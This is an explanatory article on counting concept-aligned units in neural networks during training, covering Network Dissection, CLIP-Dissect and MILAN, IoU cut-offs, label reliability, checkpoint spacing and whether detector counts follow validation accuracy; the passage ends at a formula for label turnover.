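# Counting concept-aligned units during neural network training, and whether the count follows validation accuracy

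## Units, concepts and checkpoints

Some single units inside a trained neural network respond strongly to one thing that a person can name, such as a car, a lamp or a striped texture. Researchers call them concept-aligned units, or detectors. They form during training without anyone designing them. Researchers can save the network at intervals, count these units at each stage and compare the count with the network's accuracy. The first such counts came from image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers later asked the same questions about learned features in language models, which are directions in a network's activations that a second, separately trained model finds.

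### Layers, units and activation maps

An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which calculates new numbers from the output of the layer before it. In a convolutional network, the layers do this with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the input. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. A high result means that the input at that position resembles the pattern in the weights. In the first layer, that pattern might be an edge at a certain angle.

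The network applies the same filter at every position of the photograph, producing a grid of numbers called the activation map. Positions in the grid correspond to positions in the photograph, but at a lower resolution. A unit, or channel, is one filter together with its map. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write the map as a function $a_u(x, p)$, the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$.

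Much of the early work uses AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained to sort photographs into 1000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Pooling layers follow some of them and shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After these come fully connected layers, in which each unit has one value for the entire image instead of a map. The last layer has one output per category. In the copy of AlexNet examined in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), conv5 has 256 units, each with a map of 13 × 13 positions, so a single photograph produces 43,264 numbers at that layer. These still count as only 256 units, because a filter that responds to lamps is one lamp detector wherever the lamp appears in the picture.

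### Training runs, checkpoints and validation accuracy

A network starts with random weights, and training changes them in small steps. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each step, or iteration, as two passes. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of labelled examples, and the system computes a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. In the backward pass, the system adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss depends only on the output scores, so ordinary training never assigns a conv5 unit anything to detect.

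An epoch is one full pass through the training images, which takes N/B iterations for N images in batches of B. Places205, a set of scene photographs, has 2,448,873 training images, so at 256 images per batch an epoch takes about 9,566 iterations, and a run of 300,000 iterations lasts a little over 31 epochs. Some papers report training length in iterations and others in epochs. Comparing them requires this conversion, because an epoch on a small dataset may take only a few hundred iterations.

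A checkpoint is a copy of all the network's weights at one point in training. Anyone who loads it can run the network as it was then on any images, including images collected after training. Researchers can therefore study a unit's history by loading successive checkpoints and examining the same filter in each.

Validation accuracy is the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly at a given checkpoint. The images have to be held out because a large network can memorise its training set. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which a convolutional network fitted even randomly assigned labels. Such a network could score very well on its training images without having learned anything useful for new ones. Places205 sets aside 100 validation images for each of its 205 categories, 20,500 in all.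 Because the categories are the same size, a network that gave the same answer for every image would score only about 0.5%. When classes are very unequal, a useless model can score highly. Google gives the example of a subtropical city with 25 days of snow in a century, where a model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate but has no predictive power.

### ImageNet and Places

Two image collections recur in this literature, and they differ in what their labels name. ImageNet's labels name objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the collection's size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which follow WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To train classifiers, researchers mostly use the subset from an annual competition. It has 1000 categories, none of which contains another, and more than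 a million training images with one label each. A photograph of a dog on a sofa might be labelled only with the dog's breed.

Places is a collection of scene images described in *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). The researchers ran image searches that combined place names with 696 common adjectives, then paid crowd workers to remove the wrong images from about 60 million candidates. The collection has 10,624,928 images in 434 categories, such as bedroom, canyon and art gallery. Most studies of units use one of two subsets, Places205 or Places365, named for their number of categories. The same word can mean different things in Places and ImageNet. For example, "elevator" refers to an object in ImageNet, but in Places it may mean the elevator's door, its interior or the lobby in front of it, depending on where the observer stands.

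Scene categories also overlap. A picture may lie somewhere between field and forest, and the crowd workers often labeled canyons and buttes "mountain". Some of a network's errors on Places are therefore probably due more to the labels than to the network. Places is still useful for studying units because its labels don't name the objects in a scene. For example, a picture of a bedroom is labeled "bedroom", with no label for the bed.

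### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

A unit matches a concept when its strong activations fall on instances of that concept and seldom on anything else. Researchers can test this by running many photographs through the network and marking the region in each where the unit's activation is high. If nearly all the marked regions contain lamps, the unit is a lamp detector. The match is a matter of degree, so counting the matching units requires a threshold. A match does not show whether later layers use the unit's response.

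In their 2015 conference paper on object detectors, Zhou and colleagues asked whether such units exist in a network trained without object labels. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One was trained on ImageNet and reached 57.4% accuracy, and the other was trained on the 205 scene categories of Places and reached 50.0%.

A preliminary test gave them reason to expect objects. They took scenes that the Places network classified correctly and removed one segment at a time, always the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct category, until the network misclassified the scene. The last version it still classified correctly contained the parts it needed to recognize the scene. For bedrooms, this version included the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. For bookstores, it included a bookcase in 96% of cases.

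Zhou and colleagues next identified which part of a photograph drives a given unit. They covered one 11 × 11 pixel patch of each image at a time, in about 5,000 places, and noted where this changed the unit's activation. The regions they found were much smaller than the upper limit set by the network's design, especially in the late layers.

| Layer | Units | Map size | Side of region allowed by the design (pixels) | Average measured side, Places network (pixels) |
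|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

Crowd workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly and described their common theme in their own words. They also marked the regions that did not fit the theme and put it into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of regions that fit its theme. The analysis kept units with a precision above 75%, which was around 60% of the units in each layer.

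In both networks the early layers held more units for simple elements and colours, and the later ones more units for objects and scenes. What surprised the researchers was the comparison between the networks: the one that had trained on scenes contained more object detectors than the one that had trained on objects. In its pool5 layer, which carries the 256 units of conv5 in shrunken form, 15 units responded to buildings and nine to people at different scales or in different activities. Six responded to lamps, each to a particular type of lamp. (Fifteen building units are fifteen detectors but only one concept, and a count can use either total.)

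Zhou and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why units detect these objects and not others, which were how often an object occurs and how useful it is for telling scenes apart. They used 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene, in which annotators had outlined the objects. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the best single clue. These figures describe one layer of one network, but they fit a simple explanation. Scenes consist largely of objects, so detecting beds helps a network tell a bedroom from a dining room, whether or not anyone has labelled the beds.

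The workers judged only a unit's strongest responses, so a unit that passed may also respond more weakly to different things. In addition, 115 of the 256 pool5 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may encode textures or parts that complement the objects, or that the network's learning may have been incomplete. A study of one finished network cannot test the second explanation, because that requires comparing the network at different stages of training. Repeating the procedure on earlier checkpoints would have been laborious, since workers would have had to judge 60 regions for each of 256 units, or 15,360 regions for one layer of one checkpoint. Counts over a whole training run became practical only with automatic methods, the first of which was Network Dissection.

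### What the count is for, and what it means to follow accuracy

Validation accuracy measures how often a network is right, not what it has learned to detect. Two networks could each classify half of all scenes correctly, one by detecting beds and bookcases and the other by detecting the colours of walls and floors. Their accuracy would be the same until someone tested them on a bedroom with unusual paint. Zhou, Bau and colleagues justify counting concept-aligned units because it gives insight that classification power alone does not. On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues are more guarded, writing that interpretable units suggest deep networks may not be wholly opaque, but that the observations so far are "just a hint". An unusual count might also reveal a fault in a training run while the accuracy still looks normal.

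Counting concept-aligned units at a series of checkpoints raises two separate questions. The first is when in training these units appear, and whether those for objects appear later than those for colours and textures. Answering it does not require measuring accuracy. The second is whether the number of units changes with validation accuracy. Knowing when the units appear does not answer this, because they could all form in the first few epochs while accuracy kept rising for another thirty.

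The claim that the count "follows" accuracy can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may provide little support for the others. The same-run reading is that the two numbers rise together over the checkpoints of a single training run. This is the easiest claim to check but also the weakest. Almost everything about a network changes during training, so the two numbers could rise together without either causing the other, as a child's height and vocabulary do.

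The between-network reading is that networks with more concept-aligned units are more accurate, usually when compared at the end of training. This comparison avoids the problem that the unit count and accuracy can both change as a single network trains. However, the networks may differ in depth, width or training data, and any of these could raise both the count and accuracy.

On the causal reading, the network classifies well because it has these units. Bau and colleagues note that a unit that activates on trees may reflect a spurious correlation or may play a causal part in how the network represents trees. A graph of unit count and accuracy cannot show which is true. The direct test is ablation, where the experimenter sets the unit's output to zero, leaves the rest of the network alone and measures how much accuracy is lost. Even a clear result would apply only to the particular units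 tested. If a network depends heavily on its one lamp detector, it does not follow that a second lamp detector, or a hundred more detectors of other things, would make it more accurate.

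## How the concept-aligned units of one checkpoint are counted

In the 2017 conference paper that introduced Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues replaced the crowd workers' judgements with a fixed set of images whose contents people had already labelled. A program runs the network on these images and measures how much each unit's strongest activations overlap with each labelled concept. The procedure needs no training and doesn't change the weights, so it works on any checkpoint.

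### The Broden probe set

The images come from Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset Bau and colleagues made by merging five existing ones. Every label is an English word in one of six categories. Zhou and colleagues give the numbers in their longer account of the method.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
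| Object | 584 | 491 | a set of pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | a set of pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | a set of pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | a set of pixels |

The researchers put the total at 1,197 concepts. The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", and dropped 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept a concept only if at least ten images showed it. People outlined the objects and parts, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

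One pixel can have several labels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit that is active there overlaps with all three concepts at that pixel.

### From activation map to label

The program first runs every Broden image through the network and collects the activation values of a unit $u$ at every position of every map. It then finds the threshold $T_u$ that only 0.5% of these values exceed. An AlexNet conv5 map has 169 positions, so on average less than one position per image exceeds $T_u$. A unit that detects something specific will have many such positions in a few images and none in the rest. Because each unit has its own threshold, units with larger activations overall have no advantage over units with smaller ones.

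A 13 × 13 map is much coarser than the outlines in Broden, so the program enlarges each map to the resolution of the labels. It uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring positions by weighted averaging. The unit's mask, $M_u(x)$, consists of the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_u$. The mask is binary, so a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest response in the dataset.

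Next, the program compares the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels of image $x$ that carry the label $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over many images before the division, so a picture with a horse filling the frame affects the score for "horse" more than one with a horse in the distance. They include only images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. Without this rule, responding to a striped shirt in a street photograph would lower a stripe detector's score if nobody had labelled the photograph's textures.

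A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. Many units exceed the threshold for more than one concept, and the program then labels the unit only with the concept that has the highest IoU. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different labels among its units.

Suppose that a unit's mask covers 50,000 pixels in the scored images, the label "car" covers 70,000, and they share 10,000. The union is 50,000 + 70,000 − 10,000 = 110,000 pixels and the IoU is 10,000 / 110,000 = 0.091, so the unit counts as a car detector. If they shared only 4,000 pixels, the union would be 116,000 and the IoU would be 0.034, below the threshold of 0.04. The unit qualifies if at least 4,616 pixels are shared, which is about 9% of its mask, so most of a car detector's mask can lie on other things.

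A low IoU threshold is less lax than it sounds, because a unit with a low IoU can still discriminate well. In a 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues, one unit of a scene classifier had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. Yet its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other object classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A mask that contains only a unit's strongest responses may cover an airplane's tail and miss the rest, which lowers the IoU without making the unit a worse detector.

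### Which concepts can reach the cut-off

Size alone limits how high a score can go. Let $q$ be the share of the scored pixels that the mask covers, and $p$ the share that the concept covers. Their intersection cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger. It follows that

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

with equality only when one region lies entirely inside the other. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% cannot reach 0.04 even if every pixel of the mask falls on it. A concept that covers less than 0.02% cannot reach it either.

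Between these limits, the cut-off requires a larger share of the mask to fall on the concept when the concept is larger. Solving the IoU formula for the overlap gives this minimum share as $\frac{0.04}{1.04}\left(1 + \frac{p}{q}\right)$.

| Share of scored pixels covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU at $q$ = 0.5% | Share of the mask needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
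| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The bound penalises colours most. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels on average. To count as a detector for such a colour, a unit needs about 74% of its mask to fall on it, while 8% would be enough for an object that covers as many pixels as the mask. The bound also excludes concepts that are rare in Broden, even if they fill much of each image they appear in. A concept with the minimum of ten images, filling a tenth of each, covers just 0.005% of the pixels in a scored set of 20,000 images of equal size. At $q$ = 0.5%, its IoU cannot exceed 0.01.

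These figures assume that $q$ is 0.5%, and often it isn't. The program sets the threshold over all of Broden but scores a texture only on images with texture labels. A stripe detector might cover 3% of the pixels in those images and almost none elsewhere. For a texture that covers 2% of those pixels, the detector's bound is 0.67 instead of 0.25. Enlarging the maps also changes $q$ slightly. (The workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) defines the 0.5% as a share of pixels, while the longer papers define it as a share of map positions.) Colours are labelled automatically in every image, so $q$ should stay close to 0.5% for them.

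The choice of 0.5% therefore partly determines which kinds of concept the method finds. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25% to 4% on conv5 of an AlexNet. They found fewer objects below 0.5%, while at higher values more units received labels for colours, textures and other generic concepts. One unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both became detectors of "brown". The bound helps to explain this, because a mask that covers 4% of the pixels can reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept of any size above 0.16%.

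Changing the 0.04 cut-off also changes the number of detectors, so a count is meaningful only together with its settings. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks nevertheless remains stable. Their 2020 version of the method kept the 0.04 cut-off, raised the activation share to 1%, and replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a second network that marks which pixels belong to which of 1,825 concepts. With these settings, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These 93 concepts can't show whether VGG-16 has more or fewer detectors than a network scored on Broden.

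### Total and unique counts

In the workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues reported the total number of matching units and the unique count for the object detectors of four networks, two with the AlexNet architecture and two with the much deeper ResNet. The last column is the total divided by the unique count.

| Network | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected | Units per object |
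|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

With AlexNet, the Places network leads by both measures, as it did when crowd workers judged the units. With ResNet, the ImageNet network has 84 more detector units, but the Places network detects nine more distinct objects. Zhou and colleagues write that, for a given architecture, more object detectors emerge in the network trained on scenes, but for ResNet this is true only of the number of distinct objects. The most frequent detectors in both ImageNet networks respond to dogs, which is unsurprising because many ImageNet categories are dog breeds.

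The unique count became the standard measure because, as Zhou and colleagues argue, it better captures the diversity of what a layer detects. But when only one unit matches a concept, a drop in that unit's IoU from 0.041 to 0.039 removes the concept from the count, although the unit has hardly changed. A concept with nine detectors would stay in the count if one of them dropped out this way. Reporting both numbers takes no extra work, since the program has to label every unit anyway.

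### The human check and the known biases

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people accept the automatic labels. They showed raters a word or short phrase and 15 images in which the regions that most strongly activated a unit were highlighted. The raters voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units for the earlier study of object detectors, but the raters did not know the source of each phrase.

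| Layer of AlexNet | Units in the check | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels come closest to the human ones at conv5, the layer whose units most studies count. At this layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for the 23 texture units. They accepted 96% of the human labels for those texture units. A count of conv5 textures is therefore much less trustworthy than a count of conv5 objects, which affects any comparison of when the two kinds appear.

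The 71% is not an error rate for the count, because the check left out the 62 conv5 units for which people had found no valid description. Network Dissection can still label such a unit if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, and the published acceptance rates don't measure how often people would have accepted those labels.

Zhou and colleagues list five biases in the method, four of which can make it miss detectors. It cannot find a concept that Broden lacks, and some concepts, such as the corner of a room, are hard to name. A unit may detect something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and score too low on "chair" to count. Several units may also represent a concept jointly while none of them matches it alone. This is also why Bau and colleagues could lower the count by mixing a layer's units without reducing what the layer can discriminate. The fifth bias is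 that the enlarged map will be a few pixels off if a unit does not respond most to the centre of its image region.

The fifth bias raises the count for large networks, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units corrects for this but can change how networks rank. Among the architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the highest ratio of unique detectors to units.

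Keeping only a unit's top label also hides any other concepts it responds to. For example, one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, responds to both horses and dogs, but it can contribute only one of the two to the count.

### Scorers that need no pixel labels

Adding even one concept to Broden requires outlining it in many photographs. Two methods from 2022 avoid this by using models that connect images with language.

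Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. CLIP-Dissect takes any collection of images and any list of words, and finds a unit's label in three steps:

1. It multiplies each image vector with each word vector. The products form a table that shows how well each word fits each image.
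2. It runs the same images through the network under study and averages the unit's activation map over all positions, which leaves one number per image.
3. It selects the word whose pattern of fit across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activation.

The measure of similarity in the third step matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng compared four measures on units whose meaning they knew, namely the 1000 output units of an ImageNet classifier, each of which stands for one category. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, gave the right category for about 10% of the units on average over four sets of probe images. The best measure, which they named SoftWPMI, was right for 77%. For a word $t$ and a unit $u$, it is

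$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1 + w_x\,(P(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log P(t)$$

Here $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$, and $w_x$ is a weight that falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have weight zero. The second term, with $\lambda$ set to 1, lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer. A unit's score can therefore change when other units change, even if its own activations stay the same.

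CLIP-Dissect was more accurate than Network Dissection where the two could be compared directly. On 267 output units of a Places365 classifier whose category names also occur in Broden, it found the exact name for 58%, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. It was also faster, labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. At those speeds, labelling a hundred checkpoints would take about six and a half hours with CLIP-Dissect and more than sixteen days with Network Dissection.

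The averaging in the second step discards where in the image the unit was active, which causes errors on simple patterns. CLIP-Dissect labelled a first-layer unit that probably detects blue as "underwater", and one that probably detects stripes as "zebra". It failed to identify a third unit's response to white backgrounds. For someone tracking when colour and object detectors appear, a wrong label is worse than a missing one because it can cause a colour detector to be counted as a scene or animal detector.

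CLIP-Dissect gives every unit a word, so counting requires a cut-off here as well. Oikarinen and Weng based theirs on ratings by two evaluators, who looked at the ten images that activated a unit most and rated its label 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The average rating over randomly chosen units was 0.655. The cut-off is a SoftWPMI score of 0.16, the lowest score above which the average rating reached 0.75. With this cut-off, 69.7% of the units in a Places365 network and 77.8% in an ImageNet network count as interpretable. The cut-off therefore depends on the judgment of two people, who gave the same rating for only 68.4% of the units.

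The second method, MILAN, writes a phrase instead of choosing a word. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, marked the active regions and asked three people per unit what the regions had in common. They trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit with active regions $E$, MILAN searches for the description $d$ that maximises

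$$\log P(d \mid E) - \lambda \log P(d)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. The first term rewards descriptions that a person would probably give for these regions, and the second penalises those that people give for units in general. The phrases can express what no Broden label does. One unit in a scene classifier responds to grass when there are animals nearby and not to grass alone.

Hernandez and colleagues measured how similar the automatic descriptions were to human ones on four networks held out of training, using a score computed with a language model. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN, because people write phrases and Network Dissection outputs single labels. MILAN's errors include calling brass instruments noodle dishes and describing the surroundings instead of the marked region. The researchers present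 these tests as a sanity check on their models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. MILAN's free wording also complicates the unique count, because someone has to decide whether "dog faces" and "heads of dogs" are one concept or two.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, put all three methods into a common form. They define a concept scorer as anything that returns a similarity between a unit and each concept on a list. The unit's label is the most similar concept, and the unit counts as interpretable if that similarity exceeds the scorer's threshold. Researchers can then swap scorers without changing the rest of the analysis. The resulting counts still differ in scale, since an IoU of 0.04 and a SoftWPMI of 0.16 measure different things.

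### How reliable the labels are

Most of the ratings above are flawed because people saw only the images that activated a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active on only the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet", but a rater who sees just those three pictures would also accept "animal", since it describes all of them. The IoU is computed over all six pictures and is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

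To test this more generally, they took 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit and altered the concept data behind correct labels. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a concept that is too narrow. In the other they added false positives until the concept had doubled in size, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. They also scored how well each measure separates correct from incorrect labels on units with a known meaning, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows four of the measures.

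| Measure | Units whose score fell, labels deleted | Units whose score fell, labels added | Separation of correct from incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| WPMI, the basis of SoftWPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Rating only the top images never exposed a label that was too broad. The acceptance rates for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect are therefore probably too generous, since raters would also have accepted "grass" for the unit that needs animals nearby. For WPMI, Oikarinen and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, because it passed with some settings and failed with others. (Two of them developed CLIP-Dissect, so they had no obvious reason to be hard on it.)

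IoU is one of only five measures that passed both tests, which supports Network Dissection's scoring rule, though Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure. Correlation did better on the units with known meanings, probably because it uses the full range of activations. IoU first reduces activations to active or inactive, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that it is hard to find one threshold that suits every unit. Network Dissection applies the same 0.5% cutoff to all units, including detectors of things as different as sky and door handles.

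## How the count is followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Scoring several checkpoints of one run gives a series of counts. To trace how the network changed during training, a researcher has to choose the checkpoints well, measure each one the same way and record more than the total count.

### Choosing the checkpoints

Networks usually change most at the start of training, so evenly spaced checkpoints can miss much of that change. In a Places205 run of 300,000 iterations, thirteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 23,000 iterations apart, and the first would come more than two epochs into training. Some units have their labels long before that. Zhou and colleagues found a conv5 unit that detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint's iteration number is a fixed multiple of the previous one. Saving at iteration 100, at every doubling after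 that and at the end also takes thirteen checkpoints, but seven of them fall in the first epoch.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how unevenly OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, changes during training. The profile of a Python construct, such as a for loop, records how much more strongly each neuron responds to the construct than to the same word used in another way. Wilam repeated the measurement with newly drawn prompts and used the distance between the two profiles as a unit of noise. Over 1,000 training steps, the typical profile moved by 8.56 of these units at the start of the record and by 3.56 after 84 billion tokens (word fragments) of training.

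Wilam's schedule has twenty evenly spaced checkpoints up to that point, then fifteen more, each at about 1.25 times the token count of the one before, up to two trillion tokens. If all 35 were evenly spaced, they would be 58 billion tokens apart, and only one would fall in the stretch where Wilam has twenty.

Other measures show the same early change. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that, during 400 epochs of training on part of ImageNet, the interpretability of the units changed mainly in the first 100. *LatentLens* (2026) examines checkpoints of a connector that feeds image features into a language model, taken at steps 100, 1,000, 6,000 and 12,000. At step 1,000, 67% of the image tokens were interpretable in the language model's first two layers and 17% in the deeper ones. By step 6,000, the percentages in all layers were close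 to their final values. Evenly spaced checkpoints at steps 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 might not have shown the gap between the early and deeper layers.

Logarithmic spacing leaves long gaps between checkpoints late in training, which is a problem when looking for faults. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) followed a VGG16 network trained with too high a learning rate (the size of the training steps). Its units lost most of their variety between epochs 12 and 13. Checkpoints at epochs 8 and 16 would have shown this drop but not how quickly it happened. A run that might fail therefore needs some closely spaced checkpoints throughout.

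A series of checkpoints can show only which two checkpoints a change occurred between, and only if the change exceeds the noise. In Wilam's record, the change between neighbouring checkpoints exceeded one noise unit for every construct except the value None, which fell short in two pairs. Someone counting detectors could run a similar check by scoring the same checkpoint on two halves of the probe set.

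### What to keep fixed and what to recompute

The probe images, concept list, scorer and cut-off have to be the same at every checkpoint. When Wilam kept the network the same and changed only the proportions of the prompts, the typical profile moved by 2.34 noise units. Khan and colleagues tracked three units with three scorers, and one unit took a different path with Network Dissection, which labelled it "amphitheatre" instead of a texture. Replacing the Broden labels with 20,000 common English words made less difference, and the three units still ended near the same concepts.

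Using the same probe set throughout also cancels some errors when checkpoints are compared. A concept that Broden lacks is missing at every checkpoint, so its absence can't by itself make the count rise or fall. Errors that depend on what a unit detects do not cancel. The 0.04 cut-off is much harder for a colour detector to meet than for most object detectors, so a unit that switches from detecting a colour to detecting an object can enter the count without becoming more specific.

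The activation threshold $T_u$, by contrast, has to be recomputed at each checkpoint. If all of a unit's activations double between two checkpoints and nothing else changes, the recomputed threshold also doubles, so the mask and the IoU stay the same. With the old threshold, the mask would grow. Applying the final checkpoint's thresholds to early checkpoints with smaller activations would leave many masks empty, and detectors would seem to appear only once the activations had grown large enough. Network Dissection avoids this error because it calculates $T_u$ from whatever network it is given.

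Because the threshold is recomputed, the mask covers about 0.5% of the positions even when a unit responds faintly, so it doesn't show how strongly the unit responds. Dividing each neuron's response by its usual spread caused a similar problem in Wilam. The spread shrank during training, so the divided responses grew for 144 of 169 constructs while the raw responses shrank for 148. Recording the raw value of $T_u$ at each checkpoint would reveal a change in response strength.

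Units that are almost never active need a separate rule. If fewer than 0.5% of a unit's values are above zero, $T_u$ is zero, and a mask of all pixels that reach $T_u$ covers all of every image. The mask's IoU with any concept then equals the share of pixels that the concept covers. For an average colour this share is 9.1%, so the formula alone would count a dead unit as a colour detector.

### The count of an untrained network

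The series should begin with the network's random starting weights. The count may be above zero even then, because a random filter still responds to something, and the program picks the best match for it from more than a thousand concepts. Zhou and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet among their test networks for comparison.

An experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that even some labels above the cut-off do not depend on learned weight values. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then removed 40% of its weights and reset the others to their random starting values. Over eight rounds, the number of interpretable units rose, and units that had matched nothing began to match simple concepts such as colours. Training had influenced which weights were removed, but the remaining weights still had their random starting values.

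Selectivity in a trained network can also fall below the untrained baseline. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied a vision transformer (an image network without convolutional layers after its input). They counted the neurons that respond to stripes at one angle and compared each layer with the same layer before training. Training increased the number of these neurons in the early and middle layers but reduced selectivity for angle in the deep ones. Without the baseline, the neurons left in the deep layers might have looked like a result of training.

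Mohan and colleagues also tested whether each neuron's selectivity could be due to chance. They shuffled the angle labels many times, recomputed the score each time, and counted the neuron only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores reached the real one. Because the real score was the best over five stripe widths, they took the best of five for each shuffle too. About 5% of neurons with no real preference would still pass. An equivalent test for detectors would shuffle the concept labels among the probe images and keep the highest IoU over all concepts each time.

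### Changes that a count hides

The number of detectors can stay steady while the layer changes a lot. In the following invented series, a layer has 40 detectors at each of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Total | Colours | Textures | Objects | Units with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 20 | 12 | – |
| B | 40 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 10 |

Between A and B, eight colour and texture detectors become object detectors, and two object detectors switch to other objects. The counts by category reflect the first eight changes but not the other two. Between B and C, ten units again change label, but each stays in its category. For example, a horse detector becomes a cow detector and a cow detector becomes a horse detector. The total and the counts by category therefore stay the same, and the number of unique detectors may too.

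Label turnover measures this directly. Let $D_t$ be the set of all pairs of a detector and its label at checkpoint $t$. The turnover between $t$ and a later checkpoint $t'$ is

$$1 - \frac{|D_t \cap D_{t'}|}{|D_t|}$$

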